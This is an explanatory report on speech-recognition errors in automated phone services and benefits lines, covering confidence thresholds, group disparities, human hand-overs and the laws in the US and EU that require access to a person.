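Many speech recognisers give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. An office can set a threshold, such as 0.8, and program its phone system to repeat the question or transfer the call to a person when an important word scores lower. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of words scored 0.9 are correct.

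In practice, confidence scores miss many errors and flag many correct words. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine speech recognisers. Depending on the recogniser, low scores flagged 36 to 64 percent of the errors, and only 41 to 55 percent of the flagged words were wrong. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after learning which words were wrong. Underlining low-scoring words made little difference when 36 people corrected transcripts. They removed 48 percent of the errors with underlining and 47 percent without it.

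A word that the recogniser leaves out gets no score, so a missing "not" can't trigger a hand-over. Kuhn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that scores become less reliable as the recogniser's accuracy falls. If so, they are least reliable for the speakers it misrecognises most often. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that some errors caused by noise also get deceptively high scores.

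### Answering only when confident

Selective classification means that a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, τ. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = P(confidence ≥ τ)

selective accuracy = P(correct | confidence ≥ τ)

If people handle everything below the threshold, a group's coverage equals its exposure. Raising the threshold usually improves average accuracy, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that it can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. The study used five datasets of photos, chest X-rays and text on which models were known to rely on misleading shortcuts.

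In one task, the model judged how two sentences relate, and the shortcut was the presence of negation words. When the model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next worst. The worst group's error rate therefore went from 1.5 times the next worst group's (35 against 23 percent) to five times (25 against 5 percent). On photos of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell.

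To explain this, Jones and colleagues used the margin, which is the confidence score, made negative if the answer is wrong. A threshold removes answers with margins near zero. The worst groups had unusually many confident mistakes, with margins far below zero, so the threshold did not remove them. Training a model to be about equally accurate for every group before adding the threshold largely solved the problem, but it required group labels in the training data. None of the tests used speech, so the size of the effect may differ on a phone line, but a recogniser that makes confident mistakes on one dialect would produce the same pattern.

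Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases a person should handle, sometimes by comparing its likely accuracy with the person's. In 2018, Madras and colleagues added a penalty for unequal errors between groups. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that current benchmarks don't test fairness, deferral and staff workload together.

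Deferral may also change how well people decide. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer diagnosis made up 3 percent of the training images. When the system was set to pass about 10 percent of all cases to a person, it passed on 38 to 48 percent of those with the rarer diagnosis. The researchers then had 226 people sort pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People identified smooth galaxies correctly 72 percent of the time when half their pictures were smooth, but only 62 percent when nine in ten were. They seem to have begun to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers.

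These were kinds of pictures, not groups of people, and the participants were not experts. But the experiment casts doubt on an assumption behind many deferral systems, that staff are equally accurate whatever mix of cases they get.

### More hand-overs, longer waits

Good calibration can cause the opposite problem. If a recogniser is less accurate for a dialect and its confidence scores reflect this, it hands over more of that dialect's calls to a person. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that the machine handles the same share of each group's calls at every threshold only if the groups' confidence scores have the same distribution. Setting the same maximum error rate for every group doesn't help, because the machine then serves the group with more errors less often, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026)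 warns.

Suppose an automated phone line hands over 10 percent of group A's calls and 30 percent of group B's to a clerk, and each caller handed over waits 40 minutes. Averaged over all of each group's calls, the wait is 4 minutes for group A and 12 minutes for group B.

The gap grows if the groups need different clerks. WLRN (2025) reports that Spanish-speaking callers to Florida's benefits line waited 54 minutes on average and English speakers 13. The figures come from 348 test calls by the Hispanic civil rights group UnidosUS, described in *One year later*. With those waits and the same hand-over rates, Spanish speakers would wait an average of 16.2 minutes per call and English speakers 1.3. Cresta (2025), which sells AI for call centres, reports that 45 percent of the Spanish test calls and 5 percent of the English ones were cut off before anyone answered.

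Being sent to a person is not a hardship if someone answers quickly. On the city information line in Riverside, California, where the AI is optional, 93 percent of callers choose a person, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). An office with a long queue should therefore add staff before it lowers the threshold, because a lower threshold shortens the wait by sending fewer cases to a person, which lets more errors through.

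### The work that callers do

Callers have often tried several times to make the software understand them before a person takes over. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) reports on interviews and an online survey of 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. When voice technology failed, 82.8 percent repeated themselves. In Atlanta, 58.1 percent changed how they spoke, such as by switching to another variety of English. At the other three sites, where the questionnaire was more detailed, 71.3 percent slowed down and 72.9 percent spoke louder.

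One Gulf Coast participant described putting on "my white voice" for Siri. Someone in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Many blamed themselves even though they knew the technology had not been designed for people like them. About half (49.8 percent) stopped using it. People lose more by giving up on a benefits line than on a smart speaker.

The study has no comparison group of mainstream speakers, so it can't show how much extra work dialect speakers do. But it does identify a weakness in service records. If a caller succeeds on her fourth attempt by dropping her dialect, the log records a completed task, and the recogniser may look accurate for that dialect when it isn't.

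### Late hand-overs

A field experiment at Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao suggests that the timing of a hand-over matters. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled simple requests. The researchers compared the agent's chats with similar ones that workers handled alone:

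| Why a person took over | Chats | Duration | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request was beyond the AI | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 954 | 40.8% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| The worker chose to step in | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | 3 points fewer (possibly chance) | 0.52 lower |

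Workers usually stepped in before the software issued a frustration alert. After an alert, they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw less chance of rescuing the conversation.

But the experiment randomly assigned only the workers, not the reasons for taking over. Customers who became frustrated may already have had harder problems, and matching can't fully correct for that, so the experiment is suggestive evidence for early hand-overs. The results aren't broken down by dialect, though people whom software often misunderstands presumably become frustrated more often.

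Some systems never complete the hand-over. The consumer advocate Christopher Elliott describes in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* how a PayPal bot offered Amy Pollick a person, and how she typed "Yes" four times without reaching one. In a poll for Parloa, a company that sells such bots, more than half of US adults said they try to get round them, and 43.9 percent of those shout "human" or "person", reports Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*. A phone line should also accept a key press, since the recogniser may miss the word. (From January 2027, California will give customers a right to a person within 15 minutes or by appointment within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).)

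### The person at the other end

The clerk may see only the faulty transcript, where "$450" looks normal. Tools from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce give staff the conversation history or an AI-written summary, but *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) found no sign that these tools test whether the employee has understood it.

People also trust software too readily. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green's 2022 argument that human oversight of government algorithms tends to become a rubber stamp. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident, but missed silent defects because they ran only generic checks. Better software can weaken oversight further, because staff who rarely need to step in lose practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this leaves them least prepared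 for the rare cases where they matter most.

Some callers reach a person who doesn't speak their language. CHCF (2023) reports that in a RAND study of access to mental health care, 22 percent of Spanish-speaking callers who reached a scheduler were either cut off or told that nobody could speak Spanish. Even when the caller and clerk share a language, the clerk may have trouble understanding the same voices that the software does, as Dheram and colleagues' results for human transcribers suggest.

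Other staff understand the problem but can't fix it, like the Social Security employees who could not open a caller's full file. One of Elliott's readers tried to correct the date of a doctor's appointment, but the employee kept repeating a set phrase, and the reader eventually accepted the wrong date.

### What makes a hand-over work

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends starting the hand-over before the user has to insist, explaining it, and passing on the full history so that nobody has to repeat anything.

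A caller who doesn't have to repeat anything, however, gets no chance to correct the $450. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to make their own decision before seeing it, although they liked this arrangement less. A clerk could ask for the wage before looking at the recorded figure, and take less important details from the log.

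| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The hand-over starts early | Suggestive results from Taobao |
| Every caller can trigger it, for example with a key | No direct test, but a key press needs no speech recognition |
| The clerk can hear the recording as well as read the transcript | No direct test |
| The clerk asks for the decisive facts before seeing the machine's version | Experiments on other kinds of decision |
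| The clerk speaks the caller's language or has an interpreter | Test calls show what happens otherwise |
| The clerk can change the record | Callers' and advocates' accounts |

An office also has to check that its staff actually review the machine's output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at how often reviewers change the output, how long they take and whether a different person hears appeals. Reviewers can also change correct records, so a high rate of changes doesn't prove that the review is good. For the automated part, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes counting how many necessary confirmations an agent requests, how many errors it recovers from and how many turns each recovery takes. Breaking these counts down by group would reveal a gap like the one between 80 and 50 percent in the example.

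### When to pay for a person

A hand-over is worth its cost when:

(machine's silent-error rate − staff's silent-error rate) × harm per error > extra cost of staff

Suppose a clerk costs $10 more per call than the machine and makes silent errors in 0.5 percent of calls. In the example, the machine makes them in 1 percent of group A's calls and 7.5 percent of group B's. The clerk is worth the extra cost if an error would do more than $2,000 of harm to a caller in group A, or more than about $143 of harm to a caller in group B. A rule based on the average caller would send too few of group B's calls to staff.

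The office would have to label its callers to apply a separate rule to each group, but it can set different rules for different tasks. When the agents in τ-Elicitation decided for themselves how to check, they got 60 percent of dates, 47 percent of phone numbers and 2 percent of medicine names right in all three test conditions (ordinary, noisy and interrupted calls). A clinic should not let such an agent take spoken medicine names.

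Improving the recogniser can reduce silent errors as much as better repair can. Cutting group B's error rate from 15 to 5 percent would leave 25 silent errors per 1,000 calls, while raising the share of errors the office catches from 50 to 80 percent would leave 30. Doing both would leave 10. A better recogniser also means callers repeat themselves less and the queue is shorter, but it takes time and suitable recordings to develop, and personal speech models so far help only a few people.

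Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much staff time a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. An office with 10,000 requests a month would need 960 more reviews each month with the first system.

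The cheapest improvement to a wage line may be to let callers key in the amount. This removes the recogniser from the step where an error does the most damage, and leaves staff more time for callers who can't use a keypad.

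## Legal duties to offer a person

An office can decide when offering a person is worth the cost, but some laws require it to offer one. The duty may depend on contact with an automated system, a decision made by software, or the caller's language or disability. Most of the newest laws apply to companies, so they usually do not bind a benefits office.

### When a machine answers

California has two recent laws on automated customer service, AB 1609 for large companies and AB 578 for food delivery apps. Spain's Ley 10/2025 sets minimum standards for customer service, and EU Directive 2023/2673 covers financial contracts made at a distance, such as online.

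| Law | Who must comply | What they owe | Applies from | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1609 | Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or an appointment within one business day | 1 January 2027 | Public prosecutors, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one |
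| AB 578 | Food delivery platforms | A person, promptly, if the automated system can't deal with the problem | 1 January 2026 | No penalty of its own |
| Ley 10/2025 | Companies of any size in utilities, transport, post, telecoms and finance, and large companies in other sectors | A person on request at any point, normally within three minutes | 28 December 2026 | Fines under consumer law |
| Directive 2023/2673 | Sellers of financial services who use online tools | A person on request before the contract, and afterwards in justified cases | 19 June 2026 | National authorities and courts |

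Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), and Slashdot gives the start date. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), is less strict than the 15-minute limit suggests, because a company only has to make a good-faith effort, which it can show by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply. Customers can't sue, and hospitals are exempt for almost everything patients phone about, including appointments and bills.

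Software that often misrecognises someone's speech may miss their request for a person. A company complies if customers can ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests", and the "or" seems to let it rely on speech alone. The 15 minutes run from the request, so if the recogniser turns "agent" into "urgent", the company's log will contain no request and no delay. An early version of the bill required a complaints process for customers who could not get help from a person, which might have exposed such failures, but legislators removed it.

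The office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), the bill's author, argued that delays in reaching a person can affect access to medicines, health care and utility accounts. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a union that represents call-centre staff and has an interest in keeping their jobs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant at once. But only 16 percent of that group, or about 13 percent of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. Many people who prefer a person might therefore hang up before the 15 minutes are over.

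Critics won several changes. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called an early five-minute limit too rigid. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the bill covered free services and could apply to Californians living elsewhere. The final law has a longer limit, exempts services with a free option and defines customers by their account address. InternetWorks, an industry group, told the Senate committee that time limits push staff to put speed ahead of solving problems. The final law doesn't address this objection, and a hurried clerk is less likely to ask for the amount again before trusting the bot's record.

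The California Legislature's *AB-578 Food delivery platforms* (2025) also requires platforms to connect customers to a person promptly if the automated system can't address their concerns, and to offer a clear way to contact a person. It doesn't define "promptly" or specify who decides that the system has failed. A bot that wrongly treats a question as answered, as the Social Security bot did with some callers, would not hand the customer over. The law has applied since January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22599.2*.

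### Spain's three-minute rule

Spain's law (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) is much stricter. It bans companies from using automated systems as their only form of customer service. Companies must let customers ask for a person at any moment, and must answer 95 percent of these requests, "on average", in under three minutes. They can't cut off a call because the wait is long. A phone call counts as answered only if the customer has been able to explain the problem and ask for a person, so having a bot pick up is not enough.

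Outside the named sectors, a company comes under the law if it has at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Separate rules for banks and telecoms companies take priority where they exist. The law's preamble still mentions six months to adapt, but the binding text gives companies twelve months, and KPMG (2026) puts the deadline at 28 December 2026.

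The law gives older and disabled callers priority, and deaf customers can choose text messaging or sign language video interpretation alongside the phone line. Companies that provide recorded phone information must also offer messaging and video calls for people with dysarthria and for people with cerebral palsy who don't speak. Customers in regions with a second official language, such as Catalan, can ask for service in that language, but the law doesn't give Arabic or Romanian speakers a similar right.

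A company can meet the 95 percent target while failing one small group. If people with a speech disability make 3 percent of the requests, a company could keep all of them waiting for an hour and still answer 95 percent of requests within three minutes. Companies must have an accredited auditor check their service measurements every year (every two years for some smaller firms) and must publish the audit, but they don't have to break the results down by group.

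The law's rules on receipts may do more to address silent errors than its right to a person. Customers can ask for a receipt that records the content, date and time of a complaint or request, which gives them a chance to spot a misheard detail. The company must also record the call if the customer agrees, but it may keep a transcript instead of the recording. If the transcript has the same mistake as the receipt, the company will have no evidence of what the customer said.

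The Spanish law also applies to the central government and its agencies, but someone claiming a benefit may not qualify as a customer. The law defines customers as people who have bought something, signed a contract or received a personalised commercial offer. To rely on the law, a claimant would first have to show that a benefits office can have "customers" in this sense.

### Human help with financial contracts

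The EU rule applies when someone is about to sign up for a financial service. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* sets out the customer's right to request and obtain human intervention if the seller uses online tools. The intervention must be in the same language as the information the seller provided before the contract. The seller must also prove that it gave adequate explanations.

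The directive's preamble, as reproduced by Eurlexa, names chatbots and automated advice as examples and says that the help should be free and available during business hours. Once the contract is made, a customer has the right only in justified cases, such as a renewal or major difficulties. A customer who tells a bank's bot to send €415 and later finds that it sent €450 would have to argue that this is a justified case.

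These rules do not cover every loan or insurance policy, because other EU laws on particular financial products replace them if those laws contain their own rules on explanations. A customer's rights in practice depend on the national law that implements the directive, which countries had to adopt by 19 December 2025 and apply from 19 June 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2023/2673*, 2023).

### When software makes the decision

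Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree, such as a refusal of credit or a cut in benefits. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards or if the person has explicitly agreed. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the result. Data protection authorities can fine companies up to €20 million or 4 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can sue for compensation.

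The word "decision" in Article 22 covers more than the final yes or no. A lender refused a woman a loan after getting her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have owed her the protection of Article 22, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not have made its decision automatically.

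The rest of the pipeline determines whether this reasoning extends to a front end that only transcribes. If a benefits office's software transcribes "$415" as "$450" and a rule then cuts the payment with no human involvement, the cut is an automated decision, even though the mistake happened in the recogniser.

The case is harder when a clerk makes the decision after reading the faulty transcript. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a credit score, which evaluates a person and predicts how she will behave. A plain transcript is supposed to record only what the caller said, so it probably falls outside the judgment, even if the clerk arguably draws on it as strongly as the lender drew on the score. A summary in which a language model describes the caller as evasive is much closer to a score.

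Other parts of the GDPR apply even when a clerk made the decision. Organisations must keep personal data accurate, and people can ask to see their data and have mistakes corrected, such as a wrong wage or a missing "not". But someone who doesn't know about a mistake is unlikely to ask for a correction.

The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to automate decisions that don't involve sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. They must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards apply only to decisions in which no person was meaningfully involved. A clerk who approves every record without checking it would probably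 not count as meaningfully involved, but a conscientious clerk who relies on a bad transcript of a call might. The caller would then lose the safeguards, even though the clerk had no better information than the software.

### The EU AI Act and US state rules

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must test the data for bias and design the systems so that staff can oversee them. This oversight requirement doesn't give a caller the right to talk to a person. Organisations that use these systems must also tell people when the software makes or helps make decisions about them.

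Article 6 exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The Act's preamble gives speech processing and the translation of initial documents as examples, on the assumption that they carry very little risk for the later assessment. That assumption is weak, since a lost "not" can reverse a fact before the assessment begins. A supplier could still use the exemption for a speech recogniser that prepares files for benefits staff, as long as the system doesn't profile people.

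An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since August 2026. This may help a caller decide whether to ask for a person.

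California's privacy regulations will cover automated decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care from 1 January 2027. Companies that let software replace human judgement in these areas must notify people in advance and usually let them opt out. Instead of an opt-out, a company can often offer an appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules. The rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover a state benefits line. They also don't cover software that only transcribes, because it doesn't replace human judgement.

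Colorado's 2024 AI law instead provided that, after an unfavourable decision, people would get an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a person. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and proposals for a narrower replacement followed. Someone making a claim would have to check which version was in force when the decision was made. The chance to correct data would help with front-end errors only if the explanation showed the facts the software used.

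### When the caller doesn't speak English well

*Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, 45 CFR 92.201) requires US health providers to have a qualified human translator review some machine translations, even if nobody asks for a person. Review is required if the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or access, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Discharge instructions will usually meet at least one of these conditions.

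The review can catch silent errors because it doesn't depend on the patient noticing a problem. A translator who compares both versions would see that "sensation" had become "poetry" or that an instruction was missing. The review can also cause delays, since a patient may be ready to go home before a Somali translator is available. The rule allows temporary help from someone who isn't a qualified interpreter in an emergency, but it has no similar exception for the review of written translations.

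The rule is less clear about a translation device that a nurse and a patient speak into. It requires a qualified interpreter whenever interpretation is necessary. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, describes the framework as neither clearly including nor excluding AI, but notes that a qualified interpreter must have proven language skills and follow interpreters' ethical principles, including confidentiality. Software can't easily meet a standard written for people, so a hospital that relies on a device alone for a consultation takes a legal risk.

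The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The ban also covers federally run health programmes and health insurance marketplaces (National Health Law Program, 2024). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) investigates complaints and can take action over a provider's federal funding. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that this affected only the provisions on gender identity, so the translation rule is still in force.

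Outside health care, the main federal law is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers any programme with federal funding. It bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin, and agencies have long treated a failure to provide language help as a possible form of national-origin discrimination. Title VI has never had a detailed rule on reviewing machine translations.

Federal support for language help weakened in 2025. In March, President Trump made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 that required agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In July, the Justice Department issued guidance urging agencies to cut non-essential multilingual services and to consider AI and machine translation. *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025), by the immigrants' rights organisation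 NILC, argues that civil rights law still protects people with limited English. An executive order can't repeal Title VI. But NILC wrote this in August 2025, before the government repealed some of the regulations that helped enforce the law, so its argument is now weaker.

### When the caller is disabled

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) often gives disabled people a stronger claim to human help than the customer-service laws do. State and local governments must communicate with disabled people as effectively as with everyone else. They must also give "primary consideration" to the kind of help the person requests. If a man with dysarthria asks a state benefits office for a clerk instead of its bot, the office must provide one or show that another method works as well. It can refuse if the request would impose an undue burden.

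An ADA regulation specifically requires automated phone systems that government offices use to receive and direct calls to work in real time for people who use assistive technology, including relay services. In a relay call, an operator or software converts text or sign language to speech and back. An office would find it hard to defend a bot that hangs up during the pauses in such a call.

Businesses that serve the public have a similar duty of effective communication. Employers must provide reasonable accommodation, such as the human captioner that D.K. requested from Intuit for her video interview. People can sue under the ADA, although workers must first go through the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The ADA doesn't cover federal agencies such as the Social Security Administration, but Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act imposes similar duties on them and on organisations with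 federal funding.

Rules about websites are more precise but have been delayed. HHS (2026) gave the organisations it funds another year to meet the Section 504 standards for websites and mobile apps. The extension doesn't remove the general duty to communicate effectively, so a clinic must still give a deaf patient a way to make an appointment.

In the EU, the European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to services such as consumer banking, online shopping and phone services. If a service requires speech, the Act's criteria call for at least one way to use it without speaking. Banks' and shops' help desks must also give information about accessibility in an accessible form. National authorities enforce the rules, and very small service companies are exempt. The Act covers only the services on its list, so it generally doesn't apply to a benefits office's phone line. It mostly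 helps people access a service, and a deaf customer who can type to a chatbot may still get a wrong answer.

### When nobody intended the harm

When a benefits office uses a speech recogniser that works badly for Black callers, the harm is rarely intentional. The main legal theory for unintended harm is disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it affects one group much more than others without sufficient justification. A bot that fails speakers of African American English (AAE) twice as often as other speakers is a natural test of that theory.

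Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, but federal agencies wrote regulations that also banned practices with discriminatory effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's policy of giving driving tests only in English, the US Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations. Since then, people have had to rely on federal agencies to enforce them.

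In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI regulations on discriminatory effects. HHS followed with a final rule in 2026, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes. An unequal error rate at a hospital or health programme is therefore much less likely to lead to federal enforcement under Title VI.

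Intent is hard to prove even if an office knows about the gap. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court distinguished adopting a policy because it harms a group from adopting it despite that harm. An office that keeps a bad recogniser to save money would usually be acting despite the harm. Its knowledge of the gap can still be evidence of intent, particularly if it fixes the same problem for other callers but not for Black callers.

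Other laws still cover unintended harm. Job applicants and employees can sue over disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, because Congress wrote the theory into that law in 1991. California law also covers discriminatory effects in programmes the state runs or funds, and individuals can sue. In the EU, the 2000 Race Equality Directive bans indirect discrimination, including in social security, and the UK's Equality Act 2010 has a similar ban. A claimant still needs evidence that the software treats one group worse, and usually only the office or its supplier has the data.

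### One misheard caller

Suppose a woman who speaks African American English (AAE) phones a US state benefits office. She tells the bot about her son, "He don't be working Saturdays." The bot's speech recogniser drops "don't", so the record shows that he regularly works on Saturdays. The office adds his supposed wages to the household's income and cuts her payment by $60 a month. She has no disability, and the call seemed to go well.

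| Legal rule | Does it cover her call? | Would it uncover the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | No, because the office isn't a company | No |
| Human review of machine translations | No, because it isn't a health translation | No |
| ADA | No, because she has no disability | No |
| Title VI | Yes, but she would have to prove intent | Not by itself |
| State disparate-impact law | In some states, such as California | Only if someone measures the error rates |
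| Notice and appeal | Yes | Yes, if the notice shows the son's wages |

Her most useful protections are the advance notice that *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) requires and the right to challenge the cut at a hearing. If the notice lists her son's Saturday wages, she can see what went wrong, but if it gives only "a change in household income", she may assume that the office knows something she doesn't. The notice arrives after the call, so she has to spend time correcting a mistake she didn't make. If the same kind of error stops her at the identity check, there may be no decision and therefore no notice.

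A law like AB 1609 for public offices would not solve her problem, because she would have the right to ask for a person but nothing in the conversation would give her a reason to do so. In the earlier example with 75 silent errors per 1,000 calls, a right that people use only after noticing a mistake would correct none of them. The law would help callers who ask for a person at the start or notice that the bot has misunderstood them. The notice can reveal some silent errors later because the office must send it without a request.

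Her dialect also falls into a gap in language law. She speaks English fluently, so rules for people with limited English don't apply, yet the software treats her English as if it weren't English. In 1979, a federal court in Michigan recognised a dialect barrier and ordered the Ann Arbor school district to help teachers take account of pupils' AAE when teaching reading. But the court relied on a law that requires schools to deal with language barriers, and that law doesn't cover benefits offices.

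If she lived in the EU and no person took part in the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR would cover the payment cut. She could also ask for her data and have the record corrected. These rights would give her a better route to a remedy than Title VI does, but they too depend on her noticing that something is wrong. A duty to confirm decisive facts would help earlier. The bot could text her "Your son works on Saturdays" for a yes or no reply before the office changed anything.

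The law would help the caller more if the facts were slightly different. If she also stuttered, the office would owe her effective communication under the ADA and might have to let her speak to a clerk from the start. If she spoke Spanish and the bot belonged to a hospital, a human translator might have to check the written instructions. AAE speakers have no comparable right to a check on how the software interpreted their speech.

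### Should services have to publish error rates by group?

The strongest reason for such a duty is that complaints can't reveal most silent errors. The woman with the missing "don't" won't report the recogniser's error if she never learns of it. A test with known answers can find the mistake, and published results would let other offices avoid the same software. Buyers currently get little of this information because few developers consider accents in their own evaluations.

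Published rates would also make disparate-impact laws more useful where they still exist. A caller in California may have the right to challenge a state office's bot that works badly for Black people, but she can't determine its error rate from her own calls. Without published rates, her lawyer would need to find many other callers or persuade a court to order the office to release its records.

There are partial models for such a duty. Spain will require many companies to publish audits of their customer service, though not to break the results down by group. The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for the specific groups they intend the systems to be used on, and to include this in buyers' instructions where appropriate. But those documents don't all have to be public, and these duties would not apply to a recogniser that qualifies for the preparatory-task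 exemption.

A paid panel of test callers avoids the obvious privacy objection because nobody has to record or guess callers' race. The main drawback is the cost. At $50 per person, eight groups of 250 people, enough to detect a five-point gap in completion rates, would cost $100,000 for the panel alone. That is a lot for a county office, but a supplier with 100 public clients could divide the cost among them, at $1,000 each.

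A badly designed duty could also produce reassuring but useless numbers. A supplier might test its product on clear recordings of familiar sentences, or score it against whichever style of reference transcript favours it. Regulators would therefore have to specify the tasks, the speakers and the scoring, and require separate results for each group, with sample sizes.

Some offices might respond by closing the phone line. This would remove the gap but leave people with no service, and it would most hurt those who can't use a website. Others might avoid testing because the results could help someone sue them. A law could reduce that risk by giving offices a fixed period to correct problems they find and publish themselves, while still requiring them to repay anyone who lost money.

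In the US, companies might also claim that forced reporting violates their freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. Error rates are better suited to mandatory disclosure because they are facts about a product's performance, whereas the California law asked companies about contested categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A state could avoid much of the dispute by making disclosure of error rates a condition of its own contracts.

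The case for reporting is convincing for suppliers that sell to many public services and for large agencies that run their own systems. They can afford the tests, and a mistake in their software can affect large numbers of people. A small office could use its supplier's results and review a sample of its own calls. Both should report errors in the facts that decide a case, as well as word error rate.
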